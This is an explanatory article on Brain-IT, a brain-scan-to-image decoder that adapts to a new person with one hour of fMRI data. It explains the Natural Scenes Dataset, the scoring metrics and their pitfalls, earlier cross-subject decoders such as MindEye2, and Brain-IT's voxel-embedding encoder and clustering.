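# Brain-IT: training on several people's brain scans and adapting to a new person with one hour of data

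## What does Brain-IT reconstruct, from what scans, and how is the result scored?

Brain-IT is an AI system that reconstructs the picture a person is looking at from a brain scan alone. Michal Irani's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel built it, and Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues described it in the preprint *Brain-IT* in October 2025. Their best-known claim is that with one hour of scans from a new person, Brain-IT does about as well as earlier systems did with 40 hours.

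*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2026) appeared in April 2026 in the proceedings of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and repeats the one-hour claim in the same words. Wide press coverage began in September 2026, when, according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, the authors publicised the work.

Brain-IT is reported to adapt to a new person with one hour of data. The hour is one scanning session from a particular experiment, and the new person took part in the same experiment. Whether two results are "comparable" depends on eight numerical scores, several of which look more impressive than they are.

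### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, the oxygen slightly changes the blood's magnetic properties, and the scanner detects the change. The scanner takes a single measurement for each small cube of the brain, called a voxel. Voxels in Brain-IT's data are 1.8 millimetres on a side, which is small for a brain scan, but each still contains a great many neurons.

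The blood response takes several seconds to rise and longer to fade, so if a new picture appears every four seconds, the responses to successive pictures overlap. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, who collected the data and describe it in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, separated the responses by fitting a statistical model. It gives each voxel one number per viewing, which estimates how strongly the voxel responded. The fitting chose a plausible response shape for each voxel from a library, removed fluctuations unrelated to the pictures, and shrank estimates that would otherwise vary wildly because neighbouring viewings are so hard to separate.

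Allen and colleagues estimate that for a typical voxel in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see, the picture accounts for about 36% of the variation in responses, even after averaging three viewings of each picture. The rest is measurement noise, and responses to a single viewing are noisier.

For Brain-IT, a "scan" of someone looking at a photograph is a list of roughly 40,000 numbers, one per voxel, mostly from visual areas. Each training example pairs a photograph with the scan recorded while a person looked at it. A decoder reconstructs the picture from the brain response, while an encoder predicts each voxel's response from the picture. Brain-IT as a whole is a decoder, but its training also uses an encoder to predict responses to photographs that the person never saw in the scanner.

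### The Natural Scenes Dataset

The scans come from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection that Allen and colleagues recorded at the University of Minnesota using a scanner with a magnetic field of 7 tesla. Hospital scanners usually run at 1.5 or 3 tesla, and a stronger field gives a clearer signal. Irani's group did not scan anyone for this work, and the applicants wrote in the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research grants, that the project "requires no human subjects".

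Eight people took part, two men and six women aged 19 to 32, according to *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, a later study that uses the same data. Allen and colleagues first gave 14 volunteers a trial scan and ranked them by the strength of their brain responses, their performance on simple tasks and how still they kept their heads. They invited the top eight, who then came in about once a week for a year.

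Participants viewed photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes gathered from the web that computer-vision researchers use to train and test models. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. Participants kept their eyes on a small red dot at the centre of the square photograph, so the scans don't record people looking freely around a scene. To keep them attentive, they were asked to press one button if the picture was new to them and another if they had seen it at any earlier point in the experiment.

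The plan was for each participant to see 10,000 photographs three times each. Of these, 9,000 were unique to that person and 1,000 were shared by all eight participants, which makes 8 × 9,000 + 1,000 = 73,000 different photographs. Beliy and colleagues give the size of the dataset as about 73,000 picture-scan pairs, which is this planned number. Each session had 12 five-minute runs with 750 picture viewings in all, so the full 30,000 viewings require 40 sessions.

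Only participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 completed all 40 sessions. The other four completed 30 or 32, partly because of summer absences and partly because the university took the scanner out of service in November 2019. Together, the eight participants saw 70,566 different photographs in 213,000 viewings. Decoding papers usually report averages over the four who finished, and Beliy and colleagues do the same so that readers can compare their results with older ones.

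The 1,000 shared photographs serve as the test. A decoder trains on the pictures unique to each person, then reconstructs the shared ones, which it has not seen in training. The test and training pictures come from the same collection, and the same scanner recorded the responses to both, so the results may not fully carry over to other settings.

### What "one hour" and "new person" mean

Twelve five-minute runs make 60 minutes, so in this literature "40 hours" means 40 NSD sessions and "one hour" means about one session. In *MindEye2*, an earlier decoder that also learns from several people, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) defined one hour of data as a participant's first session of 750 viewings. They chose the first session so that the model would have to cope with test scans from other days, when the person may have lain a little differently or been more tired.

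A one-hour session includes fewer different pictures than viewings, because some pictures repeat. By Allen and colleagues' averages, a typical session contains 577 different pictures, of which 437 appear once, 106 twice and 34 three times. About a tenth of the viewings across the experiment are of shared photographs, which have to stay out of training. The new person therefore contributes something like 500 usable pictures, compared with 9,000 for someone with the full 40 hours.

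Beliy and colleagues also report results for 15 and 30 minutes of data. An appendix equates 15 minutes with 450 fMRI samples, but at 750 viewings per one-hour session, 15 minutes would contain about 188 viewings, and 450 would take 36 minutes. At the appendix's rate, the hour of data would contain 1,800 viewings, or nearly two and a half sessions. It probably doesn't, since the paper labels the result as one hour out of 40 and places it directly beside MindEye2's one-hour result. But the shorter durations are best treated as approximate.

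The "new person" is one of the eight NSD participants, not someone newly scanned for the study. The researchers took a model trained on other participants and adapted it to one hour of this participant's data, withholding most of the 40 sessions already on file. They then tested it on the shared photographs. The published one-hour scores are averages over participants 1, 2, 5 and 7, each treated as the new person in a separate run.

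This is a reasonable way to simulate a newcomer, and Scotti and colleagues did the same when they trained on seven participants and adapted to the eighth. But it is also a favourable test, because the simulated newcomer passed the same screening, lay in the same scanner and did the same task as the others.

The scans were made in Minnesota and finished years before Brain-IT existed, but Jeffay (2026), in *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel*, wrote that the Weizmann team showed participants a surfer, a clock tower, a giraffe and other pictures while they were inside an MRI scanner. The same article quotes Irani as saying that every other model needs dozens of hours to learn to read a new person and "our model needs only one hour". MindEye2 has "1 hour of data" in its full title, so Brain-IT differs from it in how good the one-hour reconstructions are. Blizovsky (2026),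 on the Hebrew science site Hayadan, more carefully names the dataset, says it has eight participants, and explains that the hour of data adapts a system already trained on other data. A reader could still think that the new participant was a ninth person rather than one of the eight.

### From numbers to a picture

A decoder of this kind first predicts image features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture to summarise some aspect of it. The scans are too noisy and too few for the decoder to compute pixels directly from voxels.

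Brain-IT uses features from two such networks, CLIP and VGG. CLIP was trained on photographs paired with captions and gives a photograph and its caption similar numbers, so its features mostly reflect what a picture is of. VGG is an older network that was trained to name the object in a photograph. Its early layers respond to edges, colours and textures at particular places, so VGG features better reflect how a picture is laid out.

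A diffusion model then makes the image. This type of image generator starts from noise, or from a picture with noise mixed in, and removes the noise in many small steps while a set of features guides it toward certain content. Brain-IT uses the VGG features to make a rough draft of the layout, and the CLIP features guide the diffusion model as it turns that draft into a finished picture.

The generator was trained on an enormous number of photographs, and it produces a sharp, plausible image even when the scan provides very little information. Beliy and colleagues blame this for the main weakness of earlier decoders, whose reconstructions look good but often get the position, colour or even the object itself wrong. A sharp image of a giraffe is therefore poor evidence that the scan contained a giraffe's outline, because the scan may have contained little more than "animal, outdoors", with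 the generator filling in the rest. A reconstruction has to be judged by comparing it with the photograph the person saw.

### The eight scores

Researchers in this field make that comparison with a standard set of eight scores. By convention, the first four in the table are considered low-level because they relate more to how the image looks, and the last four high-level because they relate more to what it shows.

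| Score | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | Correlation between the pixel values of the reconstruction and those of the true picture | Higher |
| SSIM | Structural similarity: local agreement in brightness, contrast and pattern, in greyscale | Higher |
| Alex(2) | Two-way identification with features from the second layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network | Higher |
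| Alex(5) | Two-way identification with features from AlexNet's fifth layer | Higher |
| Inception | Two-way identification with features from Inception, a later image-recognition network | Higher |
| CLIP | Two-way identification with CLIP features | Higher |
| EfficientNet | Average distance between the two pictures' features in EfficientNet, another recognition network | Lower |
| SwAV | Average distance between the two pictures' features in SwAV, a network that learned without labels | Lower |

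The distance in the last two rows is a correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the two lists of features. A distance of zero means the features are perfectly correlated, and a distance near one means they are unrelated.

No single score is enough to judge the reconstructions. SSIM is computed in greyscale, so it ignores colour, as Beliy and colleagues point out. Pixel correlation (PixCorr) can favour blurry images. Brain-IT's rough draft has a higher PixCorr than the finished picture (0.438 against 0.386), although it does far worse on the CLIP score. In MindEye2, a last clean-up step made several of the high-level scores worse, yet human raters preferred the cleaned-up images about 72% of the time. Scotti and colleagues concluded that the standard scores deserve more scrutiny. The CLIP score also calls for some care, because Brain-IT trains toward CLIP features and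 this score, one of the eight, uses CLIP features to grade it.

Four of the eight scores measure two-way identification. Each comparison uses the features of a reconstruction, the photograph the person saw, and another photograph from the test set. It succeeds if the reconstruction's features correlate better with those of the photograph the person saw than with those of the other photograph. The score is the share of successes over all reconstructions and all other test photographs, and guessing would give 50%.

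Most of these comparisons are easy because the alternative image is a random photograph. For a reconstruction of a surfer, the alternative may be a pizza or a bathroom, so a vague blue picture with an upright figure in it would probably be good enough. Scores above 90% are therefore common in the field, and they are weaker evidence of accurate reconstruction than they seem.

A short calculation makes the point concrete. Suppose the two-way accuracy is *p*, and line up all 1,000 test photographs by how well they match a given reconstruction. The true photograph's place in that line is one plus the number of rivals that match better. There are 999 rivals, and each beats the true photograph with an average probability of 1 − *p*, so on average

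rank = 1 + 999 × (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 95% this gives 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so on average about 50 wrong photographs resemble the reconstruction more than the right one does. The right photograph ranks about 101st at 90%, 21st at 98%, and 11th at 99%. The one-point gain from 98% to 99% halves the number of wrong photographs that rank above the right one.

The formula gives a mean, so very different decoders can get the same score. One decoder might rank the true photograph around 51st every time. Another might get nine pictures in ten exactly right and guess at random on the tenth, where the average rank is about 500. Both would score 95%. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular reconstruction, but it doesn't show up in the two-way score.

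Beliy and colleagues write that high two-way scores give a misleading impression that the task is nearly solved. They add a harder test that uses the reconstruction's CLIP features to pick out the true photograph from 1,000 candidates. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. With the full 40 hours of data from participant 1, Brain-IT succeeds about 39% of the time and MindEye2 about 24%.

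## Why did earlier decoders need dozens of hours from each person?

Until about 2024, researchers usually trained a separate decoder for each person from scratch, using only that person's scans. Much of what a decoder has to learn is probably the same for everyone, such as how the CLIP features of a beach differ from those of a kitchen, but each decoder had to learn even that from one person's data. NSD made this approach practical for its eight participants, but anyone else would have had to spend 30 or 40 hours in a scanner.

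Pooling data from several people is the obvious remedy. Unfortunately, their scans don't line up.

### Different people, different voxels

*MindBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the brain region most NSD decoders use contains about 13,000 to 16,000 voxels, depending on the person. (Brain-IT uses a larger region, with 40,000 voxels.) A standard network has a fixed number of inputs, so one built for 13,000 voxels can't take a scan with 16,000. Cutting every scan to the same length would solve that problem, but the 5,000th voxel in one person's scan still wouldn't necessarily correspond to the 5,000th in another's.

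Matching voxels by their position in the brain works better. Anatomical alignment warps each person's brain onto a standard template, or matches the folds of the brain's surface, so that the same coordinates refer to the same spot in everyone. This is good enough for large features, such as the patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, point out that these patches lie in roughly the same places across people. But the finer patterns, which seem to distinguish one animal face from another, for example, have no known arrangement that is consistent across brains. Yamada, Miyawaki and Kamitani (2015), in *Inter-subject neural code converter for visual image representation*, also point out that fine patterns of activity still differ after brains are warped onto a template.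 Two voxels at the same coordinates may therefore respond to different things, in which case a decoder trained on one will misinterpret the other.

### Noisy responses and too many weights

A person's brain response to the same photograph changes from one viewing to the next. Yamada and colleagues used the correlation between a person's responses to repeats of an image as the upper limit on how well any method could predict those responses. Averaging over repeats removes some of the noise, but decoders aren't usually trained on averages. Scotti and colleagues, for example, trained MindEye2 on single viewings but tested it on averages of repeated viewings, so its training scans were noisier than its test scans.

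A network trained on few examples can memorise the noise in each scan, which gives a low error in training but poor results on new scans. The risk of this overfitting grows with the number of parameters, the values the network adjusts during training. Many decoders fed the whole scan into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. Xia, de Charette and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRAE*, counted about 1,004 million parameters per participant in a decoder of this kind, which they adapted from MindEye, the predecessor of MindEye2. Each participant had 24,980 training examples, so the decoder had about 40,000 parameters for each one.

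That ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because each example supplies many target values. In MindBridge, the CLIP features of one picture are 257 × 768 = 197,376 numbers. But those numbers all describe the same picture, and the decoder must predict them from one noisy scan.

The task doesn't require such a large network, either. Xia and colleagues' own network had about 113 million parameters for one participant, and it beat the MLP at describing pictures, locating objects in them and picking out the right picture from a set. Extending it to four participants added only about 11 million parameters per extra person, for a total of 146 million, because all four shared most of the network.

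When Scotti and colleagues trained MindEye2 from scratch on 10 or 30 minutes of scans from participant 1, with no data from anyone else, training became unstable. The decoder may have ended up producing nearly the same nonsensical picture for every scan. (These pictures scored well on SSIM, which is another reason not to rely on that score.) With more data from participant 1, the decoder trained from scratch gradually caught up with one that had first been trained on other people's scans. So a decoder can learn what it needs from dozens of hours of one person's scans, but it was unclear how much of that it could learn from other people's.

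### Matching brains by how they respond

Functional alignment matches brains by their responses instead of by position. If two people watch the same thing, their brains presumably handle similar information, so researchers can look for a mathematical transformation that relates one person's responses to the other's.

Haxby and colleagues called their version hyperalignment. Twenty-one people watched the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner, and the researchers took 1,000 voxels from each person's ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise objects. They treated the response at each moment as a point in a space with one axis per voxel, so that the whole film traced a path through that space. The paths of two people have similar shapes, but the axes point in different directions. Hyperalignment rotates one space to fit the other. If *X* holds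 one person's responses, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel, and *Y* holds the responses to match, the method finds the matrix *R* that minimises

‖*XR* − *Y*‖², subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*.

The condition on *R* allows only rotations and reflections, which leave the distances between response patterns unchanged. After the rotation, an axis stands for a weighted mixture of many voxels instead of a single voxel.

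To test this, the researchers had a classifier identify which 18-second stretch of the film a person was watching, out of more than 1,000, using only other people's responses. It was right 32.0% of the time with anatomical alignment and 70.6% with hyperalignment. In a separate experiment, ten of the participants looked at still pictures of seven kinds of faces and objects, where guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. A classifier trained on other people's responses was right 44.6% of the time after anatomical alignment and 63.9% after hyperalignment, about the same as one trained on the person's own responses (63.2%). Anatomical alignment therefore carries over a fair amount of information, but functional alignment can make other people's data nearly as useful as one's own, at least for telling seven categories apart.

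The alignment also requires data from each person. Haxby and colleagues computed it from a film recording with 2,205 measurements per person, one every three seconds for about 110 minutes. The variety of the film mattered. When they computed the alignment from the still pictures instead, it worked for pictures of that kind but not for the film.

Yamada and colleagues dropped the common space and converted one person's activity directly into another's. Their neural code converter predicts each voxel of the target person from many voxels of the source person:

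*yᵢ* = **w***ᵢ* · **x**,

where **x** is the source person's response pattern, *yᵢ* is the response of the target person's voxel *i*, and **w***ᵢ* is a list of weights. This allows any linear transformation, not only rotations. It also brings back the danger of overfitting, because the researchers had 440 training images, fewer than the number of voxels. They dealt with that by assuming that only a few source voxels matter for each target voxel, and used a statistical method that pushes the other weights towards zero. The training images were random checkerboard patterns. The converter could then predict responses to simple shapes such as a cross or a square, well enough for the researchers to reconstruct the shapes from the predicted activity. They had only three participants, though, and the images were far simpler than photographs.

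Both methods require different people to view the same images, which is a serious obstacle with NSD because its shared images are reserved for testing.

Wasserman, Beliy and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data*, got round it with encoders. Three of the paper's four authors, including Irani, later worked on Brain-IT. They first trained an encoder for each person. They then fitted a linear transformation *T* from person 1 to person 2, filling in the missing responses with the encoders' predictions. Write *F*₁(*p*) for person 1's measured response to picture *p* and *E*₁(*p*) for the encoder's prediction, and likewise for person 2. The training then asks for three things:

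- *T*(*F*₁(*p*)) ≈ *E*₂(*p*) for pictures that only person 1 saw
- *T*(*E*₁(*p*)) ≈ *F*₂(*p*) for pictures that only person 2 saw
- *T*(*E*₁(*p*)) ≈ *E*₂(*p*) for pictures that neither of them saw

The last kind is in unlimited supply, since any photograph will do.

The researchers tried this on all 56 ordered pairs of NSD participants and correlated the transformed responses with the measured ones. With as few as 200 non-shared pictures, the results were up to 75% better than with anatomical alignment. Each shared picture still helped more than a non-shared one. A transformation needed 700 non-shared pictures to beat one trained on 200 shared pictures (a correlation of 0.407 against 0.385), and 1,600 to beat one trained on 700 shared pictures (0.435 against 0.429). These correlations are low partly because the measured responses contain noise that no transformation could predict.

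A later version of the neural code converter also works without shared pictures, but uses a decoder instead of the encoders. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion and image reconstruction* (2024) describes training a decoder on the target person, then using the source person's data to fit the converter based on the content that decoder outputs. The published version, *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, reports that decoding across 94 pairs of people from different datasets was about as accurate as decoding within one person. The method only needs each brain's responses to lead to the right features for whatever picture that person saw, so two brains no longer have to produce matching responses to the same picture.

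### MindEye2

MindEye2 applies the same principle to many people at once, and it was the first prominent decoder to produce recognisable reconstructions from one hour of a new participant's data. Each participant *s* has a separate linear map, a matrix *Mₛ* that turns the list of voxel responses **x** into 4,096 numbers:

**z** = *Mₛ* **x**.

Everything after **z** is shared by all participants. An MLP turns the 4,096 numbers into a detailed set of CLIP features (256 × 1,664 = 425,984 numbers). A second network, called a diffusion prior, moves these predictions closer to the features of real pictures, and an image generator makes a picture from them. Side branches of the MLP produce a blurry draft of the layout and help match scans with pictures.

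Scotti and colleagues first trained all this on seven participants together, each with 30 to 40 hours of scans. Every training step used 63 examples, nine from each person. The meaning of the 4,096 numbers is learned during training rather than set in advance. The error is computed from the picture features at the output, so the seven maps and the shared network have to learn a common code. The participants therefore don't need to have seen the same pictures.

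To add the eighth participant, Scotti and colleagues gave that person a new linear map and fine-tuned the model, or continued its training, on that person's data. For the one-hour test, they used the participant's first session. But before discarding the other sessions, they rescaled each voxel using its mean and spread over all the training sessions. The one-hour model therefore benefited from the other 39 hours, an advantage they acknowledge and expect to be small.

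The new map is large. Scotti and colleagues give the number of voxels as 13,000 to 18,000, depending on the person, so it contains between

13,000 × 4,096 ≈ 53 million and 18,000 × 4,096 ≈ 74 million

numbers. That makes roughly 71,000 to 98,000 numbers to fit for each of the session's 750 viewings. The ratio is worse than for the billion-parameter decoder above, and it may seem odd that the method works at all.

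Part of the explanation is that the map is linear and training penalises large weights. The standard technique of this kind is ridge regression, which for a single output *y* chooses the weights **w** that minimise

Σ (*yₖ* − **w** · **x***ₖ*)² + *λ*‖**w**‖²,

where *k* runs over the training scans and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The best **w** is always a weighted sum of the training scans themselves, because any other component would increase the penalty without improving the fit. With 750 scans, each output has at most 750 free numbers, however many voxels there are. For 4,096 outputs that makes about 3 million, not 53 million or more. MindEye2 trains its maps step by step along with the rest of the model instead of solving this equation, so the count is only a rough guide. But it explains why a huge linear map can be safer than a smaller network with more freedom.

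Scotti and colleagues also have some direct evidence for the linear map. When they replaced it with the MLP layer from the original MindEye, using ten sessions from participant 1, the CLIP score fell from 90.5% to 86.2%, and the rate of picking the right picture out of 300 fell from 97.4% to 84.9%.

The rest of the explanation is the shared network, which already turns the common code into picture features when a new participant arrives. The new map only has to translate that person's voxels into the code. One hour of data still isn't enough to do this well. MindEye2's CLIP score was 79.2% with one hour and 93.0% with 40. With no data from the new person, there is no map, so *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026), which compares decoders on people they never trained on, had to use anatomical alignment instead to run MindEye2.

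### What MindBridge and MindTuner changed

MindBridge, from the same year, deals with the varying number of voxels before any learning. It divides each scan's list of 13,000 to 16,000 voxels into 8,192 short stretches and keeps only the highest value in each, choosing each time from two or three neighbours on the list. Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that only a few neurons respond strongly to most natural images. Every scan now has the same length, but a given position still means different things in different people, so MindBridge also needs a separate network for each person, called an embedder. The embedder turns the 8,192 values into a common code of 2,048 numbers, and a shared network called the translator turns the code into CLIP features.

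MindBridge is also designed to make the common code more uniform across people. Each person has a "builder", a network that turns the code back into a scan. During training, MindBridge encodes a scan from person A, uses B's builder to turn that code into a scan for person B, encodes the new scan with B's embedder, and penalises any difference between the two codes. This imitates two people looking at the same picture, although the training set contained no pictures that both had seen.

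For a new person, Wang and colleagues freeze the translator and train a new embedder and builder from scratch, a method they call reset-tuning. Researchers usually do the opposite with image networks, freezing the early layers and retraining the later ones. In brain decoding, the early layers are the part that differs from person to person. The team can also convert other people's scans into artificial scans for the new person, to add to the small amount of real data.

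In *MindTuner*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept MindEye2's joint training and linear maps but changed the fine-tuning. They argue that a linear map captures only what people have in common and misses each person's peculiarities. They cite an experiment in which people marked where a briefly shown target had been. The errors were consistent within a person (a correlation of 0.71) but much less similar between people (0.22).

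A more flexible model could learn such peculiarities, but it could also overfit. MindTuner compromises by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from language models. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix *W* of the shared network and adds a small correction to give *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* were 4,096 by 4,096, it would contain about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 would need only 65,536. MindTuner also adds nonlinear corrections that run directly from the raw voxels to each layer of the shared network. It trains a link from scans to text as well, and uses the category word this link retrieves to correct the content of the picture. With one hour of data, MindTuner's CLIP score was 83.5%, about four points above MindEye2's.

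Sharing a network across people doesn't automatically reduce the data requirement to an hour. Xia and colleagues trained UMBRAE on participants 1, 2 and 5 and adapted it to participant 7. It needed 30% of that participant's data, about 7,500 viewings, to match a model trained on all of that data. The shared network also did worse when they froze it than when they let it change.

### Whole scans or single voxels

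Beliy and colleagues think these earlier multi-person decoders all miss something because they treat each scan "as a single entity" and look for what whole scans have in common. They say similarities between individual voxels are much more frequent. Two people's scans may never match as a whole, yet both brains may contain many voxels that respond to faces, or to edges in the upper left of the picture. Voxels within one brain can also respond similarly to each other.

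This is only partly fair to MindEye2. Its linear map can be written out voxel by voxel:

**z** = *x*₁**m**₁ + *x*₂**m**₂ + … + *xₙ***m***ₙ*,

where *xⱼ* is the response of voxel *j* and **m***ⱼ* is the column of the matrix that belongs to it. Each voxel therefore has its own list of 4,096 numbers, which determines what that voxel contributes to the common code. Brain-IT's voxel embeddings are also lists of numbers, one list per voxel, and Brain-IT also multiplies them by the voxel's response. So MindEye2 does fit individual voxels.

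MindEye2 doesn't directly share anything about individual voxels between people. Everyone shares the 4,096-number code and the network after it, but each person has their own columns. If MindEye2 learns from 40 hours of data how to use a face-responsive voxel in participant 5, it can't apply that to a similar voxel in a new participant. All of the new person's columns, 13,000 or more, have to be learned from that person's single session.

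Within one brain, earlier decoders make a little more use of similarities between voxels than Beliy and colleagues suggest. Ridge regression builds its weights from the scans, so voxels with identical responses get identical weights, and voxels with similar responses get similar weights. MindEye2's maps should behave roughly the same way. But the similarity has to be detectable in 750 noisy viewings, and this effect doesn't extend to voxels in other people's brains.

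MindEye2's shared network works with the scan as a whole. It receives 4,096 totals of the voxels' contributions, without information about which voxels they came from. The shared networks in MindBridge and MindTuner also start from a code for the entire scan, although MindTuner's extra corrections use the raw voxels. Beliy and colleagues mention two earlier decoders that keep groups of voxels separate, but they group voxels by anatomical position, which has the drawbacks described above.

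## How does Brain-IT learn from several brains at once?

Brain-IT shares what it learns about single voxels across participants, because one network processes all their voxel embeddings in the same way. What it learns about using one voxel also applies to any voxel in anyone's brain that has a similar embedding.

The code published by Beliy and colleagues runs the training steps in a fixed order. First, an encoder learns to predict brain responses from pictures. The code then uses the encoder's embeddings to sort the voxels into clusters, and the encoder's predictions provide extra training data. Next, the decoder learns to turn scans into image features. Finally, part of the decoder trains together with the image generator.

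Brain-IT uses the same network weights for all participants, and every training example adjusts those weights, no matter whose scan it came from. It never merges two people's scans, and it reconstructs a picture using only the scan of the person who saw it.

### The Universal Brain Encoder

Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues described the encoder in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (2024), more than a year before Brain-IT. It takes a picture and the index of one voxel, and predicts that voxel's response to the picture as a single number. To predict a whole scan, it does this for each of the person's voxels, so it works with any number of them.

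The index points to the voxel's embedding, a list of 256 numbers. These start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the model to best predict the voxel's responses. The encoder gets no information about where in the brain a voxel lies or whose brain it is in, so the embedding has to describe what the voxel responds to.

The picture goes through DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabeled photographs. DINOv2 cuts the picture into small square patches and represents each patch at each of its 24 layers. The encoder uses layers 1, 6, 12, 18 and 24. The early layers mostly capture simple visual details and the later ones content, and the visual cortex has voxels that respond to each. Training changes DINOv2 only slightly, through small corrections similar to the LoRA ones in MindTuner.

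The encoder then combines the embedding with the picture features using attention. This operation compares one vector (the query) with a set of others (the keys) and uses the strength of each match as a weight.

Spatial attention decides which parts of the picture count. Some voxels respond only to a small area, while others respond to the whole picture. Let **e** be the voxel's embedding and **f***ₚ* the features of patch *p* in one of the five layers. The encoder computes

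**g** = Σ *aₚ* **f***ₚ*, with *aₚ* = exp(**q** · **k***ₚ*) / Σ exp(**q** · **k***ᵣ*),

where the last sum runs over all patches *r*. The query **q** is a linear transformation of **e**. The key **k***ₚ* combines the patch's features with a learned code for its position. The weights *aₚ* are positive and add up to one, so **g** is a weighted average of the patches. Because the keys contain both position and content, a voxel's weights can favour the upper left of every picture, say, or wherever a certain kind of content appears.

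The encoder does this separately for each of the five layers and passes each average through its own small MLP. It joins the results into one long list of features, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. Functional attention then decides how much each feature counts for this voxel:

predicted response = Σ (**e** · **u***ᵢ*) *vᵢ*,

where **u***ᵢ* is a learned vector for feature *i*, the same for all voxels. These weights can be negative, so a feature can also lower the predicted response.

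The formula shows why the encoder needs less data than an ordinary linear encoder, which would fit a separate weight for every feature for each voxel. This encoder derives all of a voxel's weights from the voxel's 256 numbers and from vectors **u***ᵢ* trained on everyone's data, so it has fairly little to learn about each voxel. Fewer than 256 numbers may be enough, because Beliy and colleagues found that the size of the embedding hardly affects the encoder's accuracy. For participant 1, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.517 with 64 numbers per voxel, 0.522 with 256 and 0.524 with 1,024.

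The error that training minimises has two parts:

loss = 0.1 × MSE − 0.9 × cos(**r̂**, **r**),

where **r̂** and **r** are the lists of predicted and measured responses, MSE is their mean squared difference, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists agree in pattern, regardless of scale. A perfect prediction gives −0.9. Suppose three voxels have responses of 2, −1 and 1. A prediction of 1, −0.5 and 0.5 has the right pattern at half the strength. Its cosine is 1 and its MSE is 0.5, so the loss is −0.85, nearly perfect. A prediction of 2, 1 and 1 gets two voxels exactly right but has the wrong sign for the other, and its loss is about −0.47. The encoder therefore mainly learns which voxels respond more and which less, and only secondarily by how much.

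Each training step uses 32 pictures and, for each picture, 5,000 randomly chosen voxels. All voxels and participants share the same weights except for the embeddings, so the participants do not have to see the same pictures. Wasserman and colleagues also did not need shared pictures, but they trained a separate encoder for each person.

Joint training helped every participant. Compared with encoders trained on one person alone, the correlation rose by about 7% for participant 1, whose responses were the easiest to predict, and by about 15% for participant 8, whose responses were the hardest. When Beliy and colleagues replaced the attention between voxels and picture with a projection into one common space for all participants, which is closer to how whole-scan decoders work, the predictions became clearly worse. This supports the voxel-by-voxel approach, although the test involved predicting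 scans from pictures rather than decoding.

The encoder predicts well, averaging 0.69 for participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 on a score that divides the squared correlation by the highest value possible given the noise. The best earlier encoder in the comparison scored 0.58, and a ridge regression from DINOv2 features scored 0.49.

### Sorting voxels into 128 clusters

Two voxels with the same embedding get the same prediction for every picture, even if they are in different brains. But voxels that respond alike won't necessarily end up with similar embeddings, because each embedding starts from its own random numbers and different embeddings could in principle lead to much the same predictions. Brain-IT depends on voxels that respond alike having similar embeddings, so this has to be checked.

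As a check, Beliy and colleagues grouped the embeddings of participants 1 and 2 into 20 clusters and looked at the pictures that activated each cluster most. One cluster responded most to food, and others to faces, text and outdoor scenes. Most of the 20 had similar top pictures in both people, although the encoder was trained on different photographs for each person. The clusters lay in nearby parts of the two brains but didn't line up anatomically. Within a region known to respond to places, the embeddings also separated voxels that responded more to indoor scenes from those that responded more to outdoor ones.

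These participants had good signals. The researchers warn that noisy data make it harder to estimate what a voxel does, and that they would probably not find regions this meaningful in people with poor signals. A map of embeddings from all eight participants still shows different people's voxels mixed together, and voxels from different visual areas in separate groups. So the embeddings seem to reflect what a voxel does more than whose brain it comes from, but probably less precisely for some people than for others.

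For Brain-IT, Beliy and colleagues cluster the embeddings of all participants with a Gaussian mixture model. This treats the embeddings as if they came from 128 overlapping clouds of points:

*P*(**e**) = Σ *πₖ* *N*(**e**; **μ***ₖ*, *Σₖ*),

where *πₖ* is the share of voxels in cloud *k*, **μ***ₖ* is its centre, *Σₖ* describes its size and shape, and *N* is the bell-shaped normal distribution. The fitting looks for the clouds that make the actual embeddings most probable. Each voxel then belongs to a single cluster.

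The eight participants have between 39,198 and 39,548 voxels each, or 315,647 in total. An average cluster contains about 2,500 voxels, around 300 from each person. One person's voxels in a cluster don't have to be next to each other, and their number can differ from person to person. The method treats two similar voxels the same way whether they come from one brain or two.

Clustering gives different people's scans a common structure, since cluster 50, for example, represents roughly the same kind of response in everyone. The next network also needs much less computation, because comparing all pairs of 128 clusters takes 16,384 comparisons per scan, instead of 1.6 billion for 40,000 voxels.

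Other decoders group voxels by anatomy. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) describes one that summarises each brain region as a vector and processes these vectors with a network shared by 93 participant entries from eight datasets. Its only participant-specific part is an optional embedding for each person, with none for individual voxels. This makes it easier to include many people, but it relies on each region having much the same role in everyone. Brain-IT instead has to estimate each voxel's role from the person's own responses.

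### Making synthetic fMRI

Once the encoder works, it can predict a scan for any photograph, so the decoder doesn't have to rely on the limited number of real scans. Beliy and colleagues took about 120,000 photographs without scans from the unlabelled part of COCO and predicted how each of the eight participants would respond to them. They call these photographs "external images", and the predicted responses are the synthetic fMRI.

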